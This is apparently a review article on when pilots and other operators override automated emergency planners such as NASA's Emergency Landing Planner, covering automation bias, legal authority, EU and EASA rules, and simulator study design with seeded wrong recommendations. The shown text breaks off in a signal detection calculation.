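# Human override of automated emergency planners under time pressure: the evidence from aviation

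## What does an emergency planner do, and what counts as overriding it?

An emergency planner is a system that generates possible responses to an emergency, scores them and presents them in ranked order. The operator is the person who decides and acts, such as a pilot, a flight dispatcher or an emergency call-taker. An operator can follow the top recommendation or override it. Overriding means rejecting, changing or stopping what the system recommends or does. Most research on whether people override at the right moments comes from aviation, where the usual decision is about a diversion, which is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination.

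On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10 flying from Denver to Chicago, broke apart. Debris cut the hydraulic lines, leaving the crew without any working control surfaces. A flight instructor who happened to be on board regained some control by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on landing at Sioux City, and 185 of the 296 people aboard survived. Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues began with this accident in their 2009 paper, *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*. They argued that although pilots train hard for emergencies, structural damage makes it harder for them to judge intuitively which options are still good. Flight 232, for example, turned right more easily than left and had to land very fast. The team developed NASA's Emergency Landing Planner (ELP) to help crews of damaged aircraft choose a runway.

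### How the ELP ranks runways

The ELP needs data on the aircraft's position, the weather and terrain around it, the runways within range, and the aircraft's current flight envelope. The flight envelope is the range of airspeeds, bank angles, vertical speeds and altitudes at which the aircraft can still operate.

The program uses these data to build a roadmap, a web of points in the air joined by straight legs, or "edges". The points include the aircraft's present position and an approach point for every runway within range, which can mean hundreds of airports for an aircraft at high altitude. In the version NASA installed in an airliner simulator in 2010, the roadmap had 1,000 points, each joined to its 100 nearest neighbours, for 100,000 edges in all (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*).

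Each edge then gets an estimate of the chance that the aircraft will come through it safely. The 2009 paper gives the arithmetic in its original form. For a leg of *D* nautical miles through bad weather, the chance of success is

(*P*stable × *P*w^*S*)^*D*

where *P*stable is the chance that the damaged aircraft stays under control for one mile, *P*w is the chance that a healthy aircraft gets through a mile of light weather, and *S* is the severity of the weather from 1 to 5. The team set *P*w at 0.9. Even a healthy aircraft therefore has about a 59 percent chance per mile in the most extreme weather, and about 7 percent over five miles. The authors conceded that these values may be too low, but they wanted routes that stay away from storms.

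The planner assesses runways in a similar way. An aircraft needs roughly 40 feet of runway for each knot of groundspeed at touchdown, so one that must land at 180 knots needs 7,200 feet in still air but 6,000 feet into a 30-knot headwind. If the runway is 6,000 feet long and there is no wind, the formula cuts the chance of success to 0.83. The calculation also includes crosswind, visibility, cloud ceiling, the number of people living under the approach path, and the airport's fire and medical services. The 2009 model expresses the total risk as expected deaths, so that people on the ground count as well as those on board.

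With 100,000 edges, there are too many possible routes to try them all, so the ELP uses A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search method that extends the most promising unfinished route first. To measure how promising a route is, the program multiplies together the chances of success of the legs already in it, according to Kurklu, Meuleau and colleagues in *Demonstration of the Emergency Landing Planner*. It then estimates the rest optimistically, as if the aircraft could fly straight to the approach point with no weather in the way and then land.

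Suppose one partial route has a 0.95 chance so far and an optimistic estimate of 0.90 for the rest, which gives 0.855 overall. Another partial route comes to 0.833, so the search extends the first. If the next leg meets a thunderstorm and the overall figure drops to 0.70, the search returns to the other route. Once a finished route scores at least as high as the optimistic estimate for every unfinished one, the roadmap can't contain a better route. In the NASA scenarios, the search usually examined only about a fifth of the edges.

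That guarantee covers the roadmap and not the sky. Routes through a random web of points can be crooked, so the program runs a second, local search to shorten and smooth them. The simulator version produced its list, ordered from lowest to highest risk, in under six seconds, and could refresh it as the aircraft moved or the weather changed. (Kurklu and colleagues describe a denser version, with 2,000 points and 400,000 edges, that took up to ten.)

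According to *A fuzzy based site selection framework for emergency landings of commercial aircraft*, most published methods rank airfields by their features alone and ignore the route. An example from the 2009 paper shows why the route matters. For a damaged aircraft over north-eastern Arizona, the top option was runway 03 at Flagstaff, by a path around a line of thunderstorms. Runway 21 at the same airport was closer and had better winds, but the path to it led through the storms. When the researchers reduced the aircraft's range, the detour was no longer possible and the runways at Winslow moved to the top. Because the ranking depends on the range figure, a crew with reason to doubt that figure can also question the ranking.

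### What the crew sees

Airline pilots enter routes on a pair of small keypad-and-screen units near the throttles. In the NASA simulator, the crew opened the page for departures and arrivals and pressed the button labelled 6R to bring up the "Emergency Pages", which listed up to five options each. Each entry gave the airport, the runway and its length, the distance and the compass bearing. Short codes below the entry showed the main risks, such as RL for runway length and CE for a cloud ceiling close to the permitted minimum.

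To select an option, the pilot pressed the button to its left (1L for the top entry), and the proposed route appeared as a dashed white line on the map display. To inspect an option, the pilot pressed the button to its right, which opened a page with the airport's runways and current weather. The aircraft's course changed only when the pilot pressed the EXEC key, which made the proposed route active and turned the line solid magenta.

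The crew saw a ranked list of runways but not the risk figures behind it. Meuleau and colleagues had described their estimates in 2009 as a rough means of ranking and did not intend to display the numbers. There is a good case for hiding them, since a figure such as 0.83 would suggest more precision than the model has. But without them, the crew cannot tell from the list whether two runways are almost equal in risk or whether one is safe and the other dangerous. The single-colour screen also could not show how severe each coded risk was.

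### Ranking, commanding and acting

Other cockpit systems give the crew far fewer options. When another aircraft comes too close, an airliner's collision avoidance system calculates an escape manoeuvre and issues one urgent command, to climb or to descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate to command opposite directions, so a pilot who does the reverse of the command may fly into the other aircraft's path.

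Some systems act by themselves. For example, the adaptive controller in the ELP's simulator stabilised the damaged aircraft by moving whatever control surfaces still worked, without the crew having to approve each movement.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to classify such systems. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. At the bottom of the paper's ten-level scale, the computer gives no help. Further up, it offers a set of alternatives, then a smaller set, then a single suggestion. Above that, it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves or, at a higher level, unless the operator vetoes it in time. At the top, it decides and acts without the operator.

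The ELP automates nearly all of the analysis and leaves execution to a key press. Its level of automation at the decision stage is harder to classify, because it shows many alternatives but in effect suggests one by ranking them. The collision avoidance system suggests only one option, and the adaptive controller automates the execution.

What counts as overriding a planner depends largely on what happens if the operator does nothing. A crew that ignores the ELP's list stays on its old route, but if a system is already acting, a crew that does nothing has in effect agreed to the action.

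Some products combine these kinds. Garmin's Smart Glide, an emergency function for aircraft that have lost engine power, recommends an airport and uses the autopilot to hold the best gliding speed. The pilot can then steer towards an airport or have the autopilot do it, according to the aviation news service AIN (2022). A pilot using Smart Glide may therefore need to reject a recommendation and, soon afterwards, stop an action.

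### The forms of override

The mildest way to override a ranked list is to choose a lower entry. In the ELP, this takes no more effort than accepting the top one, since the pilot just presses a different button.

An operator can also keep the recommendation and edit it. NASA's engineers wanted pilots to be able to change an emergency route just as they would any other. One simulator crew did something similar when they flew to the top-ranked runway but turned more tightly than the planner proposed and joined the final approach farther out. If overrides were counted by destination alone, this crew would be recorded as having accepted the advice. A more fundamental edit would change the planner's criteria, for example by giving crosswind more weight. The 2009 paper left open whether pilots should have that power and how they could use it with so little attention to spare.

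A crew can override the planner by setting aside its list and making their own plan. Sometimes this is the only adequate override, because the list may not include the best option. The ELP ranked only officially recognised airports and runways, so a crew that preferred a field or a highway had to find it without its help.

Finally, an operator can disengage a system that is acting, for instance by disconnecting the autopilot. Under Flight Safety Foundation (2000) guidance on flying with automation, the pilot flying has the authority to do this at all times and to choose how much automation to use. Unlike the other forms of override, disengaging means that someone must immediately take over flying the aircraft.

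Accepting the top option is harder to interpret than any of these. Two crews might both press 1L and EXEC, one after opening the airport page, comparing the wind with the latest radio report and looking at the second entry, the other after reading only the top line. Both fly the same route to the same runway, and if the ranking was right, both land safely. The difference would appear only if the ranking was wrong, because the crew that checked would have had a chance to notice.

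Here, checking a recommendation means comparing it with information other than the recommendation itself. Rereading the risk codes does not count, because the same calculation produces them and the ranking. The airport page is better, but if the planner's weather data are out of date, the page may well show the same old weather. A fresh radio report is better still. A high rate of agreement with a planner is therefore little evidence of how people use it, because they may have checked the recommendation and found it right, or accepted it without checking.

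### The vocabulary of reliance

Researchers need a standard for judging a crew's decision to accept or override a recommendation that does not depend on how the flight ended, because the outcome does not always reflect the quality of the decision. A recommendation is therefore wrong if the planner ranks it first when another available option is better by a standard fixed before the trial.

Overreliance is following a recommendation that should have been rejected. For example, a crew over-relies if it flies to the top-ranked runway after the tower has reported ice on it, when the second-ranked runway is dry. Underreliance is rejecting a recommendation that should have been followed. Several crews in the ELP simulator did this when they chose a 13,000-foot runway with blowing snow and a strong crosswind over a 7,000-foot one with a headwind. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997)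 calls overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse".

Both terms describe what an operator did without explaining why. One proposed reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied it in pilots of modern airliners, call the cue a "heuristic replacement" for vigilance, meaning a shortcut that saves effort. A first officer who would normally compare the weather at three airports, but who proposes the top entry as soon as the list appears, shows this tendency even if the entry is right. A crew that checks carefully but misjudges the evidence and follows a wrong recommendation shows overreliance without automation bias.

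The same research divides the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. For example, a crew shuts down a healthy engine because of a fire warning, although the engine's other instruments are normal. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, as when fuel drains from one wing, no caution light comes on, and nobody notices the gauges.

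Some researchers trace the two errors to different causes. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, finds complacency when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. These conditions are typical of an emergency. For ranked lists, the commission error is the more obvious danger, but a list can also lead to an omission error if the best runway is missing and the crew doesn't think to look elsewhere.

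### Ranking tools in use in 2025 and 2026

Meuleau and colleagues expected certification to keep software like the ELP out of airliners for some time, and they suggested handheld devices for private pilots as an easier route. Many of the tools pilots can now use took that route. *New App Simplifies Pilot Diversion Decisions* (General Aviation News, August 2026) describes Land Now, a phone app that ranks nearby airports at the press of a button by distance, weather, runway characteristics and other factors. The app needs a connection to use live weather, so a pilot without one has to get the weather some other way.

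When an engine fails, Emergency Glide Mode in the ForeFlight navigation app lists the airports within gliding range with their runway lengths and winds, according to NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association. If no airport is in reach, it highlights possible landing sites such as fields and roads. Walsh reports in *ForeFlight Adds Emergency Glide Mode* that these sites must have at least 1,000 feet of usable length, and that a proprietary algorithm evaluates slope, obstacles, power lines and tree cover.

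When the pilot holds down one button for two seconds, Smart Glide recommends a single airport and gives a direct route to it. The pilot can select another airport within gliding range instead, according to Flying's *Garmin Smart Glide Now Free for Some Systems*. Garmin's *Glide Range Ring and Bearing to a Glide Range Airport*, a manual page from July 2026, describes a dashed line of chevrons on the map from the aircraft to the "system-selected" airport. On another display, the pilot can point a needle at the same airport using a menu option labelled "Best".

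Researchers are also developing more elaborate planners. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) presents a real-time search that weighs both the risk to people on the ground and the disruption an emergency landing would cause to other air traffic.

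## Why should the operator have the last word?

The usual case for letting an operator reject a planner's advice is about safety, and it rests on four premises:

1. The planner's model of the situation is incomplete, so it will sometimes rank a worse option first.
2. The operator sometimes knows something relevant that the planner lacks.
3. The operator can recognise, in the time available, that the top option is wrong.
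4. The option the operator chooses instead is better.

Only the first premise is about the machine. The other three are empirical claims about people, so nobody can establish them by examining the software.

The argument fails in a different way depending on which premise is false. If the planner's model were complete, no override could improve on its top option. If the model has gaps but the operator knows nothing beyond it, the operator can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones and will reject both at random. An operator who knows the missing fact but sees its importance too late will follow the wrong recommendation. And rejecting a bad plan in time does not help if the operator then picks a worse one.

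An override helps only if all four premises hold in the same emergency. To justify giving operators the last word, this must happen often enough to outweigh the occasions when they reject good advice.

### What the planner's model leaves out

Meuleau and colleagues, who developed the ELP, gave good evidence for the first premise when they listed their model's faults. They wrote that their biggest assumption was that the planner would have the damaged aircraft's complete flight envelope. Engineers can work out the envelope for an engine failure or a failed control surface in advance and store it in a library, but they cannot do this for every way a wing might tear. The adaptive controller identifies part of the envelope as it steadies the aircraft, but the rest may remain unknown. A planner that stays within the known part may rule out a short runway only because nobody has yet found out that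 the aircraft can fly slowly enough to land on it.

The ELP also assumed that the envelope would stay constant after the damage. The paper's example is an aircraft leaking fuel from a damaged left wing. The wing has lost lift, so the aircraft at first tends to roll left. As the fuel drains, the wing gets lighter, and this tendency disappears and eventually reverses. The better crosswind direction therefore depends on how long the aircraft takes to reach the runway.

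The simulator trials revealed more problems with the model. The team had set the risk from crosswinds and gusts too low for aircraft with rudder damage, which limits control over where the nose points. They had also given too little weight to touchdown speed, although a very fast landing is likely to burst the tyres. The model left out terrain roughness along and around the approach path.

Some of these gaps are easy to close. For example, a programmer can raise the weight on crosswind in an afternoon. But the authors did not know how to verify that the ELP would give the best recommendation in all cases, and they expected manufacturers to worry about liability as a result.

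Researchers on flight-planning software call the underlying problem "brittleness". Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, traced it to the designer's inability to anticipate every scenario in which people will use the system. A brittle program can plan well in all the situations its designers foresaw and then, without malfunctioning, produce a poor plan in one they didn't.

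The flight-planning program in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) searched for routes that avoided turbulence and precipitation, but it assumed the weather forecast was correct. In one scenario it proposed a route between two severe thunderstorms over Texas because the forecast showed a gap there. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown and closed the gap, so a pilot had reason to doubt the forecast even though the program's search worked correctly.

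In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues expected a computer's model of any complex real-world task to be incomplete, whichever programming technique its designers used. An emergency planner's model therefore almost certainly has gaps, but we can't infer from this how often a gap changes which option the planner ranks first.

One proposed remedy was to build "cooperative" systems instead of automated ones, so that the person and the computer work on the plan together. It relies on the person to notice what the computer has missed. In Hayes, Larson and Ravinder's summary of the 1997 experiment with poor plans, users performed better on average, but some performed worse when the tool was brittle.

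### Can the operator fill the gaps?

Terrain roughness is the clearest example in the ELP trials of pilots using information that the planner had no variable for. They considered it when choosing a runway, particularly when the aircraft was hard to control.

A human check adds little when the person and the program overlook the same risk. In the case of the changing flight envelope, the planner assumed that the damage would get no worse, and the pilots seem to have assumed the same. According to Meuleau and colleagues, the pilots did not appear to consider that the handling might deteriorate or that something else might fail, and they were content to fly fairly long distances in a badly damaged aircraft.

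Automation can also hide information from the operator. In an earlier simulator study that the ELP team described, the adaptive controller steadied the aircraft so well that pilots did not realise they were close to the limits of control. Some slowed too much on final approach, and once a control surface had no travel left, the nose suddenly dropped or the aircraft rolled upside down. The ELP team therefore added coloured bands to the main flight display to mark safe airspeeds, bank angles and vertical speeds. The simulator study suggests that the system keeping a damaged aircraft flyable can dull the pilot's feel for it, which might be expected to be the best source of knowledge that the planner lacks.

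Recognising an error also takes time, and the options change in the meantime. In one ELP run with a damaged left wing, a crew that decided at the moment of damage would have received a route beginning with a right turn. By the time the crew actually decided, the planner could calculate a new route from the aircraft's new position, but a right turn towards the chosen runway was no longer practical because the aircraft had difficulty turning right.

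Pilots who override a planner may choose a worse plan. Some crews rejected the ELP's ranking and chose the long, snowy runway at Colorado Springs, understandably, because a long runway gives more margin to an aircraft that must land fast. In almost every case they lost control during the approach or landing, whereas crews that took the top-ranked, shorter runway were generally successful. The study used only five crews and describes many of its results as anecdotal, so we can't infer from it how often pilots' choices are worse than the planner's.

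Pilots can also choose badly without a planner. While the study was under way, a UPS 747 with a cargo fire crashed in Dubai after its pilots decided to return there rather than divert to a closer airport. The smoke became so thick that the captain could no longer see his instruments.

### Responsibility and legal authority

Even if experiments showed that pilots' overrides made no difference to safety, there would still be an argument for giving pilots the last word. If a captain must answer for what happens to the passengers, it seems unfair to deny the captain control over it. This argument from responsibility does not depend on how good the planner is. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the planned European rules, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, insists that humans remain "the sole decision-making authority" and keep ultimate responsibility.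 The association also makes a claim about the present maturity of the technology, but that claim belongs to the safety argument and could stop being true.

United States law already gives pilots this authority. Federal regulation 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires. For example, if a damaged aircraft becomes uncontrollable below 270 knots, the pilot may exceed the 250-knot limit that usually applies under 10,000 feet. The pilot must send a written report of the deviation if the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one.

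The international equivalent is in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the rules of the air set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It gives the pilot in command final authority over the disposition of the aircraft and allows the pilot to depart from the rules when absolutely necessary for safety.

American airline rules give dispatchers a more limited role. Under 14 CFR 121.557, a dispatcher who learns of an emergency that needs an immediate decision must inform the pilot in command, find out the pilot's decision and have it recorded. The dispatcher may declare an emergency and act independently only if the pilot cannot be reached.

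These rules establish who decides, but they are not evidence that the pilot decides better than a planner would. They give a captain the same authority after reviewing a ranked list for 30 seconds as after reviewing it for ten minutes.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, particularly when a system gives recommendations for people to decide on.

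Article 14 directly covers some emergency call centres, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets priorities between them.

The Act's requirements reach aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. When the European Commission makes certain aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Manufacturers of cockpit equipment will therefore face these requirements in the form that aviation regulators give them.

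The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both the Act and the aviation regulation, and the final version entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Neither date settles when a cockpit planner must comply, because that depends on the aviation rules.

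### EASA's levels and proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting those rules. It classifies AI applications by how much authority they have. Level 0 covers background information processing with no link to a decision. The higher levels have sublevels, which Halldale's article and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned online summary of EASA's latest guidance paper, describe as follows.

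| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the person take in information | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Decides or acts automatically to help the person reach a goal | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | Decides or acts automatically as part of a team with the person | Oversees and can override |
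| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Supervises from a distance and can step in |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Cannot override |

A planner that ranks runways and waits for the pilot to choose fits Level 1B. Flying the aircraft to the chosen runway under the pilot's supervision would be closer to Level 2A. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. For the next several years, then, the rules for systems that only advise will matter most.

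EASA published its first proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The agency told Halldale that the requirements depend on how much authority a system has and how much harm it could cause. The proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be, and it does not let safety-related systems keep learning in operation. EASA also wants a system to be explainable and designed to suit its human users, so that operators understand its limits and "can safely intervene when necessary".

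AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, meant to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules, would follow in 2026. When EASA (2026) described its AI work to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, it listed only the first proposal.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of its AI Concept Paper, which is non-binding guidance. It adds Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposal describes two kinds of oversight for this level. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate system does the monitoring instead of a person. EASA reportedly intends both to satisfy Article 14, but delegated oversight is hard to reconcile with that article's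 requirement for oversight by "natural persons".

These proposals may not cover a planner like the ELP. It searches a map using hand-written risk formulas, whereas the 2025 proposal covers systems that derive their behaviour from data. The 2026 paper extends the guidance to symbolic AI, which draws inferences from an explicit store of knowledge, but apparently not to conventional programs whose rules are all hand-written. A planner that had learned its risk estimates from past flights would be covered. Yet pilots could over-rely on either kind of planner, and the ELP's hand-written formulas did not prevent the gaps its authors found.

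### Must anyone show that oversight works?

None of these rules clearly requires proof that operators catch wrong recommendations in the time available. The provisions on the pilot's authority don't address the question. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, and a regulator could use that word to demand tests with real operators, but the article sets no time limit or minimum detection rate.

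The certification rules for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1302 and its European counterpart, require that a trained crew be able to use installed cockpit equipment safely for its intended tasks. Manufacturers often use simulator sessions to show this. The equipment must also, where practicable, help the crew manage errors they make in using it, but this requirement doesn't cover bad advice from the equipment itself. Many ranking tools reach the cockpit as apps on a pilot's own tablet, which the rules don't cover.

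EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested they ask applicants whether the role expected of the human is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. This is the right question to ask about an emergency planner, but EASA offered it as a starting point for discussion and did not say what evidence would answer it.

Who has the last word also affects how much testing the software gets. EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A hurried glance at a ranked list is not full verification, and if a manufacturer treated it as such, the software could get less testing and no effective human check.

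### A veto in name only

The main objection to giving the operator the last word is that it may shift the blame without making anyone safer. A pilot with a failed engine might have 40 seconds to choose from a list of runways that shows no winds. If the top entry is wrong and the pilot takes it and crashes, the manufacturer can reply that its product only advises and that the pilot was free to choose another runway. The researcher Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper, because the nearest human absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The manufacturer also has less reason to fix the planner if the pilot carries the liability.

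Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong similarly argues in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that a person may be formally responsible for an outcome without having the time, information or technical means to control it.

Yi replies that authority should match what people can actually do. Regulators and operators would decide in advance which decisions the machine may take alone, which need human confirmation, and which it may take in an emergency, subject to later review. Anyone the rules make responsible would need the information, competence, time and means to change the outcome. Responsibility would also extend to the system's manufacturer, the designer who set its objectives, the company that uses it and the regulator who approved it. The system would record its inputs, the alternatives it evaluated and the reasons for its choice so that investigators could trace a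 decision.

This is a good reply to the complaint about blame. It also shows that the objection is not a reason to abolish the veto, since a pilot with a fresh weather report and three minutes to spare can make real use of it. But the reply works only if someone can tell which operators have enough time and information, and a regulator can't learn that from a job description or a button labelled "reject". The regulator would have to give crews some wrong recommendations under realistic time pressure and record how many they reject, how long they take and what they choose instead.

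## How do simulator studies test checking and override?

In a simulator, experimenters can put many crews through the same emergency and plant a wrong recommendation, called a seeded error, in some of the trials. This lets them measure how often crews catch wrong recommendations, which accident reports can't show because accidents are rare and investigators can't rerun a flight with different advice.

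### Building one study

Experimenters need an emergency that leaves the crew a real choice, because the order of a ranked list of airports makes no difference if only one runway is in reach. *DLR Project NICo* (González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues, 2025), a study at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), used jammed flaps. Shortly after take-off, the flaps of a simulated Airbus A320 stuck as the crew retracted them. The fault increased fuel consumption and landing distance, and the weather was bad at several airports, so crews had to consider carefully where to go.

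A study could use the same fault and two airports within range. The near one is 15 minutes away with a 9,000-foot runway, and the far one is 25 minutes away with a 10,000-foot runway. With its flaps jammed, the aircraft needs 7,500 feet to stop on a wet runway and 9,800 feet on a slushy one. If both runways are wet, the near airport is better because the crew can land sooner. If the near runway is slushy, the far airport is better because the aircraft would run off the end of the near one.

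The experimenters write this standard down before any crew flies. They also ask several experienced captains to rank the airports independently, with all the information and no time limit. The captains don't see the planner's ranking, because it might sway them.

For the seeded error, the planner uses an hour-old weather report and ranks the near airport first, although the tower's latest report mentions slush on the runway. The crew must be able to detect the error, so the latest report has to be on a radio frequency they would normally use. A few other pilots should try the scenario beforehand without time pressure. If they miss the slush, the clue is too obscure, and we would learn little about reliance on the planner from crews who miss it.

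Experimenters can also seed an error by having the planner leave out a relevant factor. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reports a diversion study with 32 pilots. When Hamburg airport closed, the planner recommended Hanover but did not account for the other flights that would divert to Hanover. Pilots in a preliminary focus group had raised this traffic without prompting, which was good evidence that the participants could think of it too.

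On other trials, the near runway stays wet and the planner correctly ranks it first. Without these trials, a crew that rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

The time limit should come from the emergency itself. In the imaginary study, the extra fuel consumption puts the far airport out of reach after six minutes. The experimenters also need to measure how long the check takes. If calling the tower and working out the landing distance takes two minutes, pilots could not finish the check within a one-minute limit.

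In *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid* (2012), Watts, Christmann and colleagues had eight airline pilots choose landing sites in a cockpit mock-up. Each run continued until the pilot chose, and an expert judged whether the choice had come soon enough. The expert judged only one of the 64 choices too slow, a decision that took 218 seconds after an engine failed during the climb.

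### Why some crews should get no advice

To test whether crews rely too much on a planner's advice, experimenters need to compare them with crews who get no recommendation. Suppose 12 of 20 crews follow the wrong recommendation to the slushy runway. If 11 of 20 crews with no recommendation choose the same runway, most of the errors probably have another cause, such as a habit of going to the nearest airport. If only 2 of the 20 unaided crews choose it, the advice seems to have raised the error rate from 10 percent to 60 percent. The experimenters can draw that conclusion only if they assign crews at random, since otherwise the unaided crews might be better pilots.

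The unaided crews also need the same information as the aided crews. If they had to collect the weather by radio while the aided crews read it from a table, the study could not separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the table. Zhang and colleagues gave their unaided pilots the planner's table of airports without its recommendations.

Their unranked table was still sorted by flying time, though, unless the pilot changed it. In the imaginary study, that order would put the slushy runway at the top for the unaided crews as well, so alphabetical order would be safer.

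The unaided group is also a useful comparison when the planner's advice is correct. If 18 of 20 unaided crews find the best runway but only 15 of 20 do so with a correct recommendation, the planner may be slowing crews down or leading them to second-guess it.

Watts and colleagues compared two versions of a planner, one of which had a dial for filtering out unsuitable landing sites. No group of pilots chose a site without seeing a ranking, so the experiment could test the effect of the dial but not whether seeing a ranking changed pilots' choices.

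### What each measure shows about checking

On a trial with a seeded error, a crew that accepts the planner's top option has made a mistake by the standard fixed in advance. Rejecting the option is harder to interpret, because the crew may not have noticed the error. It might avoid a slushy runway, for example, only because the captain knows a more distant airport better. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, some of the pilots who avoided Hanover had not considered the traffic. Experimenters should therefore record why a crew overrode the planner as well as which option it chose instead.

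Decision time can show that a crew accepted a plan too quickly to have checked it. For example, if calling the tower takes at least 30 seconds, a crew that decides in 10 has not called. But a slow decision is weak evidence of checking, because the crew may have been confused or busy with something else. In the experiment by Watts and colleagues, choices that the expert ranked lower took slightly longer on average than the best ones.

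The measured times also depend on when timing starts. Watts and colleagues started timing when the emergency occurred. Zhang and colleagues started when the pilot opened the planner or switched it to emergency mode, so their times exclude the several minutes pilots first spent dealing with a failed engine.

Software can log every page a pilot opens. Watts and colleagues counted how many landing sites pilots looked up in more detail, and found an average of 3.6 in familiar emergencies and 5.9 in unfamiliar ones. Pilots who opened more pages took much longer. Watts and colleagues also claim that these pilots chose significantly better sites, but the relationship was not significant in their test (p = 0.178).

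The number of pages a pilot opened is a crude measure of checking. The pages showed the planner's own scores and the data behind them, so a pilot could open them all without consulting an independent source. In the imaginary study, the most useful thing to log would be whether the crew obtained the tower's latest report.

Schmitz and Buch (2023), in *DLR-Projekt NICo*, had eleven pilots ask aloud for each weather report, runway description or fuel figure, which gave a fuller record of what each pilot sought and in what order. A quick look at the weather map could still have affected which airports a pilot asked about.

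An eye tracker records where a pilot looks and for how long. It can detect checks that need no button press, such as a glance at the fuel gauge. It can also show that a pilot never looked at a line about slush on the runway, although in a two-person crew the other pilot may have read it out. It can't show whether a pilot who looked at the line understood that the slush made the runway too short.

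Pilots who think aloud while making decisions can reveal whether they noticed the slush and how they interpreted it. But Schmitz and Buch warned that some pilots talk more than others and that nobody voices every thought. A pilot might consider returning to the departure airport and drop the idea without mentioning it. One participant found it strange to talk to himself. Two-person crews avoid some of this awkwardness because they discuss their options anyway.

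Alternatively, testers can interrupt pilots during the task. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) describes a NASA-led study in which testers asked 16 airline pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about. Such questions can reveal that a pilot's mind is wandering, but they may also bring the pilot's attention back to the task.

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which pilots rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure. González Cabeza and colleagues tested an app that ranks airports, and the twelve pilots who completed the index gave an average rating of only 7.41 out of 100. Pilots generally liked the app, and the researchers conclude that it lowers workload. But they report no group that flew without the app, and the malfunction was not urgent, so the workload might have been low anyway.

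The paper also reports no seeded error, so its favourable ratings are not evidence that crews would have caught one. A pilot can rate a planner low on trust and still follow it because there is no time to do anything else.

### The two override rates

Suppose an operator sees 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. The operator overrides 8 of the wrong ones and 12 of the 80 right ones. We can't tell from the total override rate, 20 percent, whether the operator can distinguish good advice from bad. We need to compare the override rate for wrong advice (8/20, or 40 percent) with the rate for right advice (12/80, or 15 percent).

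Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called *d′* ("d prime"). It assumes that every recommendation raises some doubt in the operator, who overrides when that doubt passes a threshold. In this model, doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong recommendations, but the curve for wrong ones is centred on a higher level of doubt if the operator can tell the difference.

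The calculation uses the threshold to find the distance between the curves:

1. The operator overrides 15 percent of right recommendations. On a bell curve, the top 15 percent begins 1.04 standard deviations above the average, so the threshold is 1.04 above the average doubt for right advice.
2. The operator overrides 40 percent of wrong recommendations. The top 40 percent begins 0.25 standard deviations above the average, so the same threshold is only 0.25 above the average doubt for wrong advice.
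3. The averages are therefore 1.04 − 0.25 apart, or about 0.78 before rounding.

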